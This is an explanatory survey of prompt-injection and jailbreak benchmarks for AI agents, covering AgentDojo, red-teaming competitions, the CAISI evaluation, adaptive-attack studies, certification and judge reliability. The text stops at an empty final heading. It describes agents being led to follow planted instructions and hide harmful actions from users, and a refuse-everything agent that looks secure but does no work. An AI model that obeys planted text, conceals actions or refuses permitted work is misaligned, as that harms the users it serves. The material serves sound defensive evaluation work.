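The benchmark pairs each user task with every injection task in the same environment. The workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 pairs. Slack adds 105 pairs (21 × 5), travel 140 (20 × 7) and banking 144 (16 × 9), for a total of 629 test cases from 97 user tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes a later version with more than 900 pairs.

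AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user task and does nothing that the attacker wanted.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the injection task.

In 2024, every model completed less than 66% of the user tasks, even without an attack. Against GPT-4o, a generic attack that addressed both the model and the user by name succeeded in 47.7% of cases. When either name was wrong, the rate fell to about 23%. The rate also varied between environments, reaching 92% in the Slack tests, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read.

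More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often tried to follow the planted instruction but failed. The scoring can also count a partly successful attack as a complete failure. One injection task required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. Its success rate was 0%, although the agent often did one of the two. To help distinguish agents that resist an attack from those that can't do the task, AgentDojo can also present the injection task as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails even then, its failure under attack is weak evidence that its defences work.

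### Why an agent that refuses everything looks secure

Suppose evaluators give three invented agents 100 user tasks, once without an attack and once with a planted instruction in each task.

| | Agent A: helpful, no defence | Agent B: helpful, some defence | Agent C: refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| Tasks completed under attack, with no side effects | 50 | 70 | 0 |
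| Attacker's goal reached | 30 | 5 | 0 |

Agent C gets a perfect score on attack success alone, but nobody would use it. The second row corrects the ranking because an agent has to do its job to score there. It also covers attackers who only want to stop the agent from working. Such an attacker would count as successful against agent C in all 100 cases.

Real defences have a milder version of this problem. Debenedetti and colleagues added a detector to GPT-4o that stopped the agent whenever it flagged a possible planted instruction. It raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful. Another defence had the agent choose the tools it would need before it read any outside material, so an agent summarising emails would have no tool for sending them. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5% without a similar loss of usefulness. But it can't help when the user's task and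 the attacker's goal need the same tools, which was true of 17% of the test cases. It also fails when the agent can't choose its tools in advance.

### The 2025 competition and the ART benchmark

AgentDojo's first attacks were generic, and Debenedetti and colleagues expected others to add stronger ones. Stronger attacks can also come from paying people to invent them. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a public red-teaming competition with $171,800 in prizes from 8 March to 6 April 2025, in which participants attacked AI agents to expose their weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others.

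*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports the results of a test in which almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, without knowing which model they were attacking. They tried to make the agent break the rules of its deployment, for example by showing one patient another patient's medical records. They could attack as the user or hide instructions in material that the agent would read. Automated judges made the initial decisions, and human experts heard appeals. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. All the models failed repeatedly, across all the targeted behaviours.

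The overall success rates of 3.4% and 12.7% are not comparable. The first comes from dividing 62,000 by 1.8 million. Gray Swan's table divides each model's failures by its total number of chats and lists rates from about 1.5% to 6.5%. The 12.7% is an average from Zou and colleagues, who measure successes per user session and report 5.7% for attacks by the user and 27.1% for hidden instructions. A session could contain several attempts, which may explain why their average is higher.

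The organisers then turned the best attacks into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. They filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and sampled up to five for each combination of model and behaviour, 4,700 in total. They keep the leaderboard private, partly so that developers can't tune their models to the attacks. On 19 models, a single query caused a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten queries, the rate was close to 100% for most models. Two of the 19, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, hadn't taken part in the competition, so the attacks also worked on models they weren't designed for.

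Newer models do better, but their results still depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from a benchmark by the same company succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The reported 63% suggests that the model is much harder to attack in some test cases than in others, so the success rate for a hundred attempts can't be calculated from the rate for one.

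*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives results from July 2026. With up to 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the rate for Sol was 3.1%, and comparing that figure with Opus 5's 2.0% would hide the tenfold difference between the two models when both face up to 15 attempts.

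### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The most important agent security benchmark of 2026 is probably the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which grew out of a second public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. "Indirect" means that the instruction arrives in outside material. Only attacks of this kind count as prompt injection here. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls them "agent hijacking".

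The benchmark covers more kinds of agent than AgentDojo. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 involve agents that use tools such as email or shopping services, 15 involve agents that write code, and 8 involve agents that operate a computer through its screen. The benchmark also tests whether the attack stays hidden from the user. Most users read only an agent's final message, so an agent that marks an important email as read and then gives a normal summary may leave its user unaware of the change. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model scores the final message for concealment. Most scenarios require the attack to pass both tests.

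In the competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tool-using agents were the most vulnerable at 4.8%, followed by computer-using agents at 3.1% and coding agents at 2.5%.

The models look less robust when measured by the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. In the main competition, this was 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The concealment rule also makes the headline rates lower than the rates of harmful action, although a user whose money is transferred by an agent still loses it if the agent mentions the transfer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only around half of those attempts also passed the test on the final message.

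Participants had more information than most real attackers. They saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. Attackers with less information would usually do worse, but more skilled attackers with the same information could do better, so the bound isn't guaranteed. The participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and most models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the rates may not apply to the products that people use.

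Dziemian and colleagues later replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The attacks worked on Opus 4.5 2.5% of the time and on Qwen3 VL, the weakest model, 53% of the time. Attacks that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark built from attacks on weak models would therefore make strong models look safer than they are.

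By autumn 2026, the replayed attacks had become much less effective. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on fewer than 1% of them. This didn't mean that the problem was close to solved. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then tested seven models with an automated attacker that could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 new scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. The next best model did so in 10, and three open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so in only one each. The researchers tested the Gemini models without the defences that surround them in finished products, so the products may be harder to attack. Argon's 34% failure rate also isn't directly comparable with the rate below 1%, because the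 34% counts scenarios after up to 320 attempts, while the lower rate counts individual replayed attacks.

Developers report these tests in different forms. In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies. Anthropic gave ART results for Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, as well as results for coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test that used known attacks. Meta used AgentDojo, and Google had published no prompt-injection result for Gemini 3. A buyer couldn't have ranked the four companies from these documents.

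### Jailbreak scores and prompt-injection scores

Jailbreak scores measure how well a model resists misuse by its own user, while prompt-injection scores measure how well it resists interference by a third party.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | Someone who controls material that the model reads |
| Usual victim | People outside the conversation | The user |
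| The attack succeeds if | The model gives help that its developer trained it to refuse | The model follows the planted instruction |
| The requested action is | Harmful whoever asks for it | Often harmless if the user asks for it |
| Matching test of usefulness | Does the model answer harmless requests? | Does the agent finish the user's task, with and without an attack? |

The difference in the requested action affects test design. Booking a hotel in Paris is acceptable for an agent unless the instruction came from a stranger's hotel review. To resist the attack, the agent has to track where instructions come from. Training it to recognise dangerous requests won't help much, because the request itself isn't dangerous.

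Many prompt-injection benchmarks blur this distinction by giving the attacker an obviously malicious goal. An agent may then refuse because it recognises the harm, even though it would have obeyed a planted instruction that looked innocent. Debenedetti and colleagues saw signs of this in 2024, when attacks rarely succeeded if the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing someone a security code. Kurakin and colleagues instead used random, harmless actions as the attacker's goals, so their scores come closer to measuring whether a model can ignore instructions from the wrong source. But those scores don't show how often an attacker could cause serious damage, because some models that accept a harmless instruction would still refuse a harmful one.

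Some researchers call an attack by the user "direct prompt injection", and the 12.7% average from the 2025 competition combines such attacks with hidden instructions. The separate rates of 5.7% and 27.1% are more useful, because few systems face both threats equally. A public chatbot that reads only its users' messages is exposed mainly to jailbreaks. If an assistant is used only by trusted staff but reads email from anyone, the main risk is prompt injection, and a good jailbreak score is weak evidence that the assistant is secure.

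## Why can a system score well and still be easy to attack?

A good benchmark score shows that most of the attacks tried against a system failed, but other attacks may still work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that there isn't one.

An image classifier's measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures it would classify correctly under every alteration the threat model permits. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound. It is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted alteration can change the model's answer.

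Suppose evaluators test a classifier on 1,000 pictures. They prove that 400 of its correct answers will hold under any permitted change, so its certified accuracy is 40%. Their attacks leave 550 pictures correctly classified, so its measured robust accuracy is 55%. The true robust accuracy is between the two, because the classifier fails on 450 pictures and the evaluators have so far found neither a successful attack nor a proof for the remaining 150. If a stronger attack breaks 70 of those, the range narrows to 40–48%. If a better proof method then covers another 30, it narrows to 43–48%.

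Both figures must come from the same model, images and threat model. A proof for changes of up to 2/255 gives no lower bound on accuracy at 8/255.

For language models, the true attack success rate is at least as high as the measured one, provided the judge's decisions are correct. A failed attack can therefore be weak evidence of robustness. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence against prompt injection with an automated adaptive attacker, which failed. The paper doesn't count this as evidence for the defence, because the attacker received no feedback that it could use to improve, and it claims robustness only to static attacks.

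### How certification works

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to produce a certificate. One is to write the network and the permitted changes as a system of constraints and have a solver search for a change that alters the answer. If an exhaustive search finds none, the answer is safe. But this problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Faster versions solve an approximate problem and are sometimes inconclusive.

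Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and takes a majority vote. The larger the majority, the larger the change to the picture that provably can't alter the result. The proof holds only with a stated probability, and it applies to the voting system, which is slower than the original classifier.

Another approach limits how fast the model's scores can change. If L is the most that the scores can move per unit of change in the picture (the Lipschitz constant), and z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the two highest scores, then no change smaller than

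r = (z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎) / (L√2)

can alter the answer, with distance measured by the ℓ2 rule. If the two scores are 2.0 and 1.2 and L is 1, r is about 0.57. This is above the 0.5 that RobustBench permits on its ℓ2 leaderboards, so the answer is safe there. If L is 10, r is only about 0.06. For ordinary networks L is unknown, and the cheapest estimate is usually far too high, so developers build networks that keep L at 1 and train them to leave a wide gap between the top two scores.

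A certificate can prove that a wrong answer is stable, so certified accuracy counts only correct answers. Certified accuracy can also greatly underestimate a model's robustness. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that when an approximate check fails, either the model is vulnerable or the approximation was too loose, and that different checking methods can give the same model quite different scores. Croce and colleagues left certified scores out of RobustBench because attacks usually estimate true robustness more closely.

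### Why large language models don't have certificates

Most large language models use attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another. Standard attention has no finite L, and Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based model with certificates as strong as those for older image networks. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the exact solvers still work only on small networks, but researchers may eventually be able to verify individual properties of much larger ones.

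Smoothing is harder to apply to text than to images because words, unlike colour values, can't be shifted slightly, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains. SmoothLLM, a defence that alters random characters in a prompt and combines the model's answers, came with the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. The certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates fall gradually instead, and replaced the assumption with a probability estimated from two known attack methods. The new certificate is more realistic, but it may not hold for an attack that behaves differently from those two.

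Researchers can certify some parts of a system, such as the component that reads images, against small changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that certifying the whole process, including how a model follows instructions, remains difficult. It is also unclear what such a proof would cover, since someone attempting a jailbreak can write anything. Evaluators of language models can therefore usually set only one of the two bounds, and how close that bound is to the true value depends on how good their attacks are.

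### Image defences that failed later tests

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning that they denied attackers a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The team defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, staying within the threat model each defence's developers had chosen. Used on their own, the six kept at most 9% accuracy under attack.

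The remaining two defences used adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked pictures. The better known one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. RobustBench now lists that method at 44.04%, so years of stronger attacks have lowered the figure by only about three points. An upper bound that many people have failed to lower further is probably close to the true value, but the bound for a new defence hasn't had that scrutiny.

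Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test has gone wrong. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because they can replace the picture entirely. If success stays below 100%, the attack is flawed. Another sign is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one, and AutoAttack's automatic warning relies on the same idea.

Developers responded to the criticism by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none had done so in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and still substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. One was k-winners-take-all, whose score AutoAttack also lowered sharply. The developers had often reused an adaptive attack designed for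 an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded with simpler attacks built from well-known tools. Some developers had claimed that their defence worked better when combined with adversarial training, but several of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

The result shows that "we tested it with adaptive attacks" is a weak assurance unless the attacks suited the defence. It doesn't show that every defence fails, because the researchers chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas.

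### The CAISI evaluation

The same thing happens with AI agents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used the AgentDojo benchmark to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model was among the best on AgentDojo at resisting planted instructions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports that the strongest of the benchmark's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

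CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, using a random selection of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace. They tested the attacks on other tasks they had set aside, so tuning to the test tasks can't explain the results. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

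The 11% was accurate for the attacks used to measure it, and this version of Sonnet did resist them much better than its predecessor. But anyone who took 11% as the risk from a determined attacker would have underestimated that risk by a factor of seven.

CAISI also repeated its attacks on five injection tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The average obscured large differences in severity, because the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, which had a high success rate.

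### *The Attacker Moves Second*

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences for language models. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, kept each defence's original test procedure where they could but replaced the attacks. For each defence, they chose whichever of three kinds of automated attack seemed most suitable. All three generate attempts and improve them using feedback from the defended system. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

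Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The automated adaptive attacks did far better:

| Type of defence | Defence | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
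| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, one of the automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded in every scenario.

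The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and for some filters the attack had access to the filter's confidence score. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. A defence that fails this test may still stop casual attackers, and they consider filters useful for this. They checked all the successful attacks by hand, since an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring program. In one experiment, the attacker raised its score merely by repeating a phrase many times.

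### Follow-up tests in 2026

Later studies have found the same gap with less powerful attackers. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built a benchmark that writes new planted instructions for each defended agent. Its attacker sees only how often an attempt succeeds and has six rounds in which to improve. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the success rates were:

| Defence | AgentDojo's static attack | AutoDojo |
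|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

AutoDojo's attack on PIGuard was much less successful than the attack by Nasr and colleagues, whose attacker had more information and resources. The set-ups differ too much to tell how much of the gap this advantage explains. Against some weak defences, AutoDojo was less successful than the static attack. Evaluators should therefore run both attacks and keep the result that is worse for the defence, as RobustBench does.

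A static attack's low success rate may not be due to the defence being tested. The static attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time when the model had no defence, so almost any defence added to it would appear to work. The choice of user tasks also affects the results. PIGuard let through 17.3% of AutoDojo's attacks when the user specified exactly what to do, but 54.2% when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained, such as a to-do list. A benchmark made up mostly of precise requests will make an agent look safer than it is for people who delegate more.

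Some defences resisted attacks better. CaMeL and ROPE track where each piece of information came from and restrict what an agent may do with it, so rewording an attack doesn't help the attacker if the restrictions are correct. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced the agent's usefulness the most on four of the five models. ROPE lowered the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points.

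*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets it was guarding. The exception, ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence but not proof, because the attacks were not a random sample of everything an attacker might try.

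Gemini 4 Argon resisted Kurakin and colleagues' automated attacker in 87% of scenarios when the attacker was limited to 150 queries, and in 66% when it had its full budget.

### Overfitting to a public benchmark

A system overfits to a benchmark when it learns to handle the test material without getting better at the task the benchmark is supposed to measure. For example, a filter that stores 500 published attack prompts and blocks only exact copies of them would score perfectly on a benchmark made of those prompts, but an attacker could get past it by changing one word.

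In practice, overfitting is usually less obvious. A developer may train a model on published prompts and hope that it learns to recognise attacks in general. Another may try ten versions of a filter and keep the one with the best AgentDojo score, which fits the filter to AgentDojo even without training on its prompts.

Nasr and colleagues argue that many defences have this problem because their developers design them against particular attacks and rely on the model to generalise. They observed that defences reporting almost no successful attacks on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that training on generated attacks gave unreliable protection when the examples covered too few strategies. On a small model, static attacks rarely succeeded against PIGuard, MELON and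 MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time.

A gap between static and adaptive results doesn't prove overfitting, however, because adaptive attacks are both new to the system and stronger, and either could explain the difference. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% therefore doesn't show that Anthropic trained Claude on AgentDojo. A better check is to use different attacks of about the same strength. *PIArena* (2026) comes closer to this by testing defences on several benchmarks, and reports that defences that work well on one often fail on others. Even this isn't conclusive, since some benchmarks are harder. There is good evidence that defences generalise poorly, but much less evidence about how often developers have trained on the test prompts.

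Attacks can overfit as well. Croce and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had tested new attacks on the same two public models so often that some of those attacks might work unusually well on them. Such an attack could do worse on a new model and make it look more robust than it is.

### When to use static and adaptive tests

A static set is still worth running. It takes little effort, and a system that fails known attacks is definitely vulnerable to them. Rerunning the set after each update also catches regressions, where the update brings back a weakness that developers had fixed. Newer versions aren't always more robust; Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for example, did worse than Fable 5 on the same test cases.

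Fixed tests also make models easier to compare. If one team spends a day attacking model A and another spends a month on model B, B may get the worse score even if it's more robust. RobustML, an earlier project that collected claims about image defences, ran no standard attacks and relied on outsiders to submit evaluations. Croce and colleagues report that too few outsiders did so, and the project no longer gave a full picture of the field. RobustBench avoids this problem by running AutoAttack on every model.

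Even CAISI's finding depended on a shared benchmark. The team could attribute the rise from 11% to 81% to better attacks because the model, the environment and the scoring program stayed the same.

A developer checking a routine update should run the same set of attacks every time, adding new ones as people discover them. A buyer choosing between models needs to compare them under equal conditions, preferably using an automated attacker with the same budget against each. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons are useful even though attackers in the 2025–26 competition beat every model at least once, because some models failed far more often than others.

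Neither test is enough to decide whether to trust a defence against attackers who study it and keep trying. That takes an adaptive test by skilled people who know how the defence works, and a report of how much time and computing power they had. Nasr and colleagues advise AI companies to give human testers full details of the defences they are attacking. If the testers still fail, the developer can say only that this team, with these resources, didn't break the defence.

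## Can other researchers obtain the same score?

Two teams can run nominally the same attack on the same image classifier and get very different results because they used different software. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured how much the software matters by running 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, five trained on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. Some of the implementations came from six public libraries and others from the attacks' inventors.

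Every attack had the same budget of 2,000 queries per picture. Each query returns either the network's answer or its gradient, so an attack that needs both at each step gets 1,000 steps. A program wrapped around the network counts the queries. Once an attack has used up its budget, the program returns only correct labels and zero gradients, so the attack makes no further progress. The program also saves the best altered picture found so far, because some attack software returns the last one it tried.

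### The optimality score

For each picture, AttackBench records the size of the smallest change with which the attack fooled the network. These sizes give a curve of robust accuracy against the limit ε, which starts at the network's clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. A better attack makes the curve fall faster and leaves a smaller area under it.

Areas from different networks aren't comparable, because the curves start at different heights. Cinà and colleagues therefore compare each attack with a reference curve for the same network, which uses the smallest change that any of the attacks found for each picture:

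Optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the network's clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the limit at which the reference curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the reference curve. If an attack never worked within this range, its area would be ρ·ε₀ and its score would be 0. An attack that matched the best known result on every picture would score 100%. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, so ρ·ε₀ is 9. If the reference area is 3 and the attack's area is 4.5, the attack scores 4.5/6, or 75%.

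AttackBench averages each attack's scores over all the networks and ranks the attacks by that average. The scores are measured against the best result so far, so an attack's score can fall when someone adds a stronger attack.

### The same attack in two libraries

APGD, the attack with automatic step sizes that AutoAttack uses, produced the clearest discrepancy. On the CIFAR-10 networks, its inventors' code scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library, scored 26%. Both figures are for the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes to colour values. Under the ℓ∞ rule that RobustBench's main leaderboard uses, the scores were closer, at 97.5% and 77.5%.

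Cinà and colleagues traced the ℓ1 gap to a default setting. The Toolbox version starts its search from five random points instead of the original's one. Extra starting points normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the query budget before the search reached smaller changes. A larger budget might therefore narrow the gap.

An evaluator who used only the Toolbox version would conclude that attackers need much larger changes than they do. Suppose a total change of 5 units is enough to fool the network on most pictures, but the Toolbox version finds successful changes only at about 12. In a test with a limit of 10, the evaluator would report high robust accuracy for a network that is easy to fool. If somebody else had tested a rival network with the stronger version, the rival could look worse even if it was more robust.

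The usual checks might not reveal the problem. With no limit on the size of the change, the original code fooled the networks on every picture, and the Toolbox version fooled them on 98.8%. Athalye and colleagues advise checking that an unlimited attack always succeeds, but an evaluator who did this would see a shortfall of only 1.2 percentage points. A second team that reran the test with the same library and defaults wouldn't find the problem either.

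Another library's version of an attack can outperform the inventors' code. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ rule, the original APGD scored 39.1% and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The original maximises the cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib maximises the difference of logits ratio. Some other implementations crashed because of programming errors. In a 2025 summary of this work, Cinà and colleagues advise evaluators to check an attack's code before relying on it, especially when a regulator will use the result.

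### How much the judge matters

Scores in tests of language models depend on the judge as well as the attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and scored the results with three judges. The first judge counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which rates how specific and convincing each answer is.

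| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the least successful according to Qwen3-30B. Much of this disagreement arose because, in 31 of 50 cases, one model had only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal phrase but gives no help with the request. The classifier wasn't always more lenient than Qwen3-30B, since it found no successes for the fictional scenario. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the judges against human labels, so their figures show how far the judges disagree but not which one is right.

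*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. The labeled answers came from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, all using HarmBench requests. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's own judge, for example, agreed with people on only 45% of one Llama model's answers to plain requests.

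For that result, people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so it doesn't cover the clear refusals that judges recognise easily. But the answers that look like successes determine the attack success rate, and mistakes in judging them can change a ranking. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 variants of a request and keeps the answer that the judge rates most harmful, so it gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

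Using several judges may not solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 that required four votes out of five, although that study used different judges.

Other studies also found large effects. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) showed that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart for the same models. *PandaGuard* (2025) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was only 0.071 to 0.126 between a judge that looks for set phrases and three language models, which agreed moderately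 with one another.

Judges given the same written definition of harm can still reach different verdicts. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models as judges in five languages and found that they mostly applied their own standard of safety, even when instructed to use another.

Some judges do agree closely on totals. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 grade 3,150 answers in ten languages. Their totals for safe and unsafe answers each differed by less than two percentage points. Most of the answers were safe, which may have made the grading easier. The gap is larger in relative terms, because GPT-4o labelled 417 answers unsafe, about 13% fewer than Claude's 478. Similar totals also don't prove that the two judges flagged the same answers.

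If evaluators know how often a judge errs, they can correct the score. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

m = s·t + f·(1 − t)

where t is the true success rate, s is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. Rearranging gives t = (m − f)/(s − f). If a judge detects 90% of real successes, wrongly flags 10% of failures and reports a success rate of 18%, the true rate is 0.08/0.80, or 10%. Half of the reported successes are then mistakes.

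The correction works only if s and f come from the same kind of answers. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and each attack.

### Sampling settings

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, varied this and other settings for four attacks on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the success rate by up to 18 percentage points, and different attacks did best at different temperatures.

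Because the ranking of the attacks stayed the same, the researchers conclude that evaluators don't need to report the target's temperature. That seems wrong for anyone trying to obtain the same score. Without it, a second team whose score is 18 points off can't tell whether it made a mistake or used a different temperature.

The judge's temperature mattered more. Monteuuis and colleagues asked for ten verdicts on each attack prompt and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". At a judge temperature of 0, the verdicts never changed. At 1, success rates were 15 to 54 points lower. Crescendo, an attack that spreads a request over several turns, fell the most, from 86% to 32%. Requiring ten identical verdicts lowers the success rate sharply when the judge is inconsistent. If a judge flags a borderline answer 90% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only about 35% of the time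 (0.9¹⁰).

The random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random choices, can also affect the score. In one test with five seeds, success rates varied by up to 20 percentage points in most set-ups and by 50 in one. But the test used only ten prompts, so a single changed result moved the rate by ten points.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness, but Monteuuis and colleagues found that some models still varied. Where a model runs also makes a small difference. According to JailbreakBench's notes on reproducibility, which appear in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the gap between running a model locally and using a hosted copy is no more than 1 to 3 percentage points.

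A second team also has to match the system prompt, since it can specify what a model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues list it among the settings that define the system under test and note that some attacks work by altering it. Neither they nor Monteuuis and colleagues measured what happens when only the system prompt changes, so its effect on the score remains unclear.

### Number of attempts

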